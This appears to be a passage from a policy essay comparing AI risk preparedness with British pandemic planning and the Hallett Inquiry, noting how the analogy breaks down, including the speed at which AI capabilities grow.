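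The comparison with pandemics is imperfect. Pandemics recur, and Britain had four in the century before Covid, whereas nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system. Officials who neglected pandemic planning therefore had less excuse than those who neglect AI. On the other hand, a new virus can emerge anywhere without warning, while a few known companies build frontier models. Governments therefore have a much better chance of preventing an AI disaster, which makes failing to try harder to excuse. Countries also might gain an advantage over their rivals by rushing AI, but none gains one by planning badly for a pandemic.

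The Inquiry also had hindsight and the legal power to demand documents. A judgement on AI policy in 2026 has to rest on what officials knew at the time and what they have chosen to publish.

Finally, AI changes faster than the viruses that planners study. Hallett asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, which is sensible for a disease. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 35-fold in three years.
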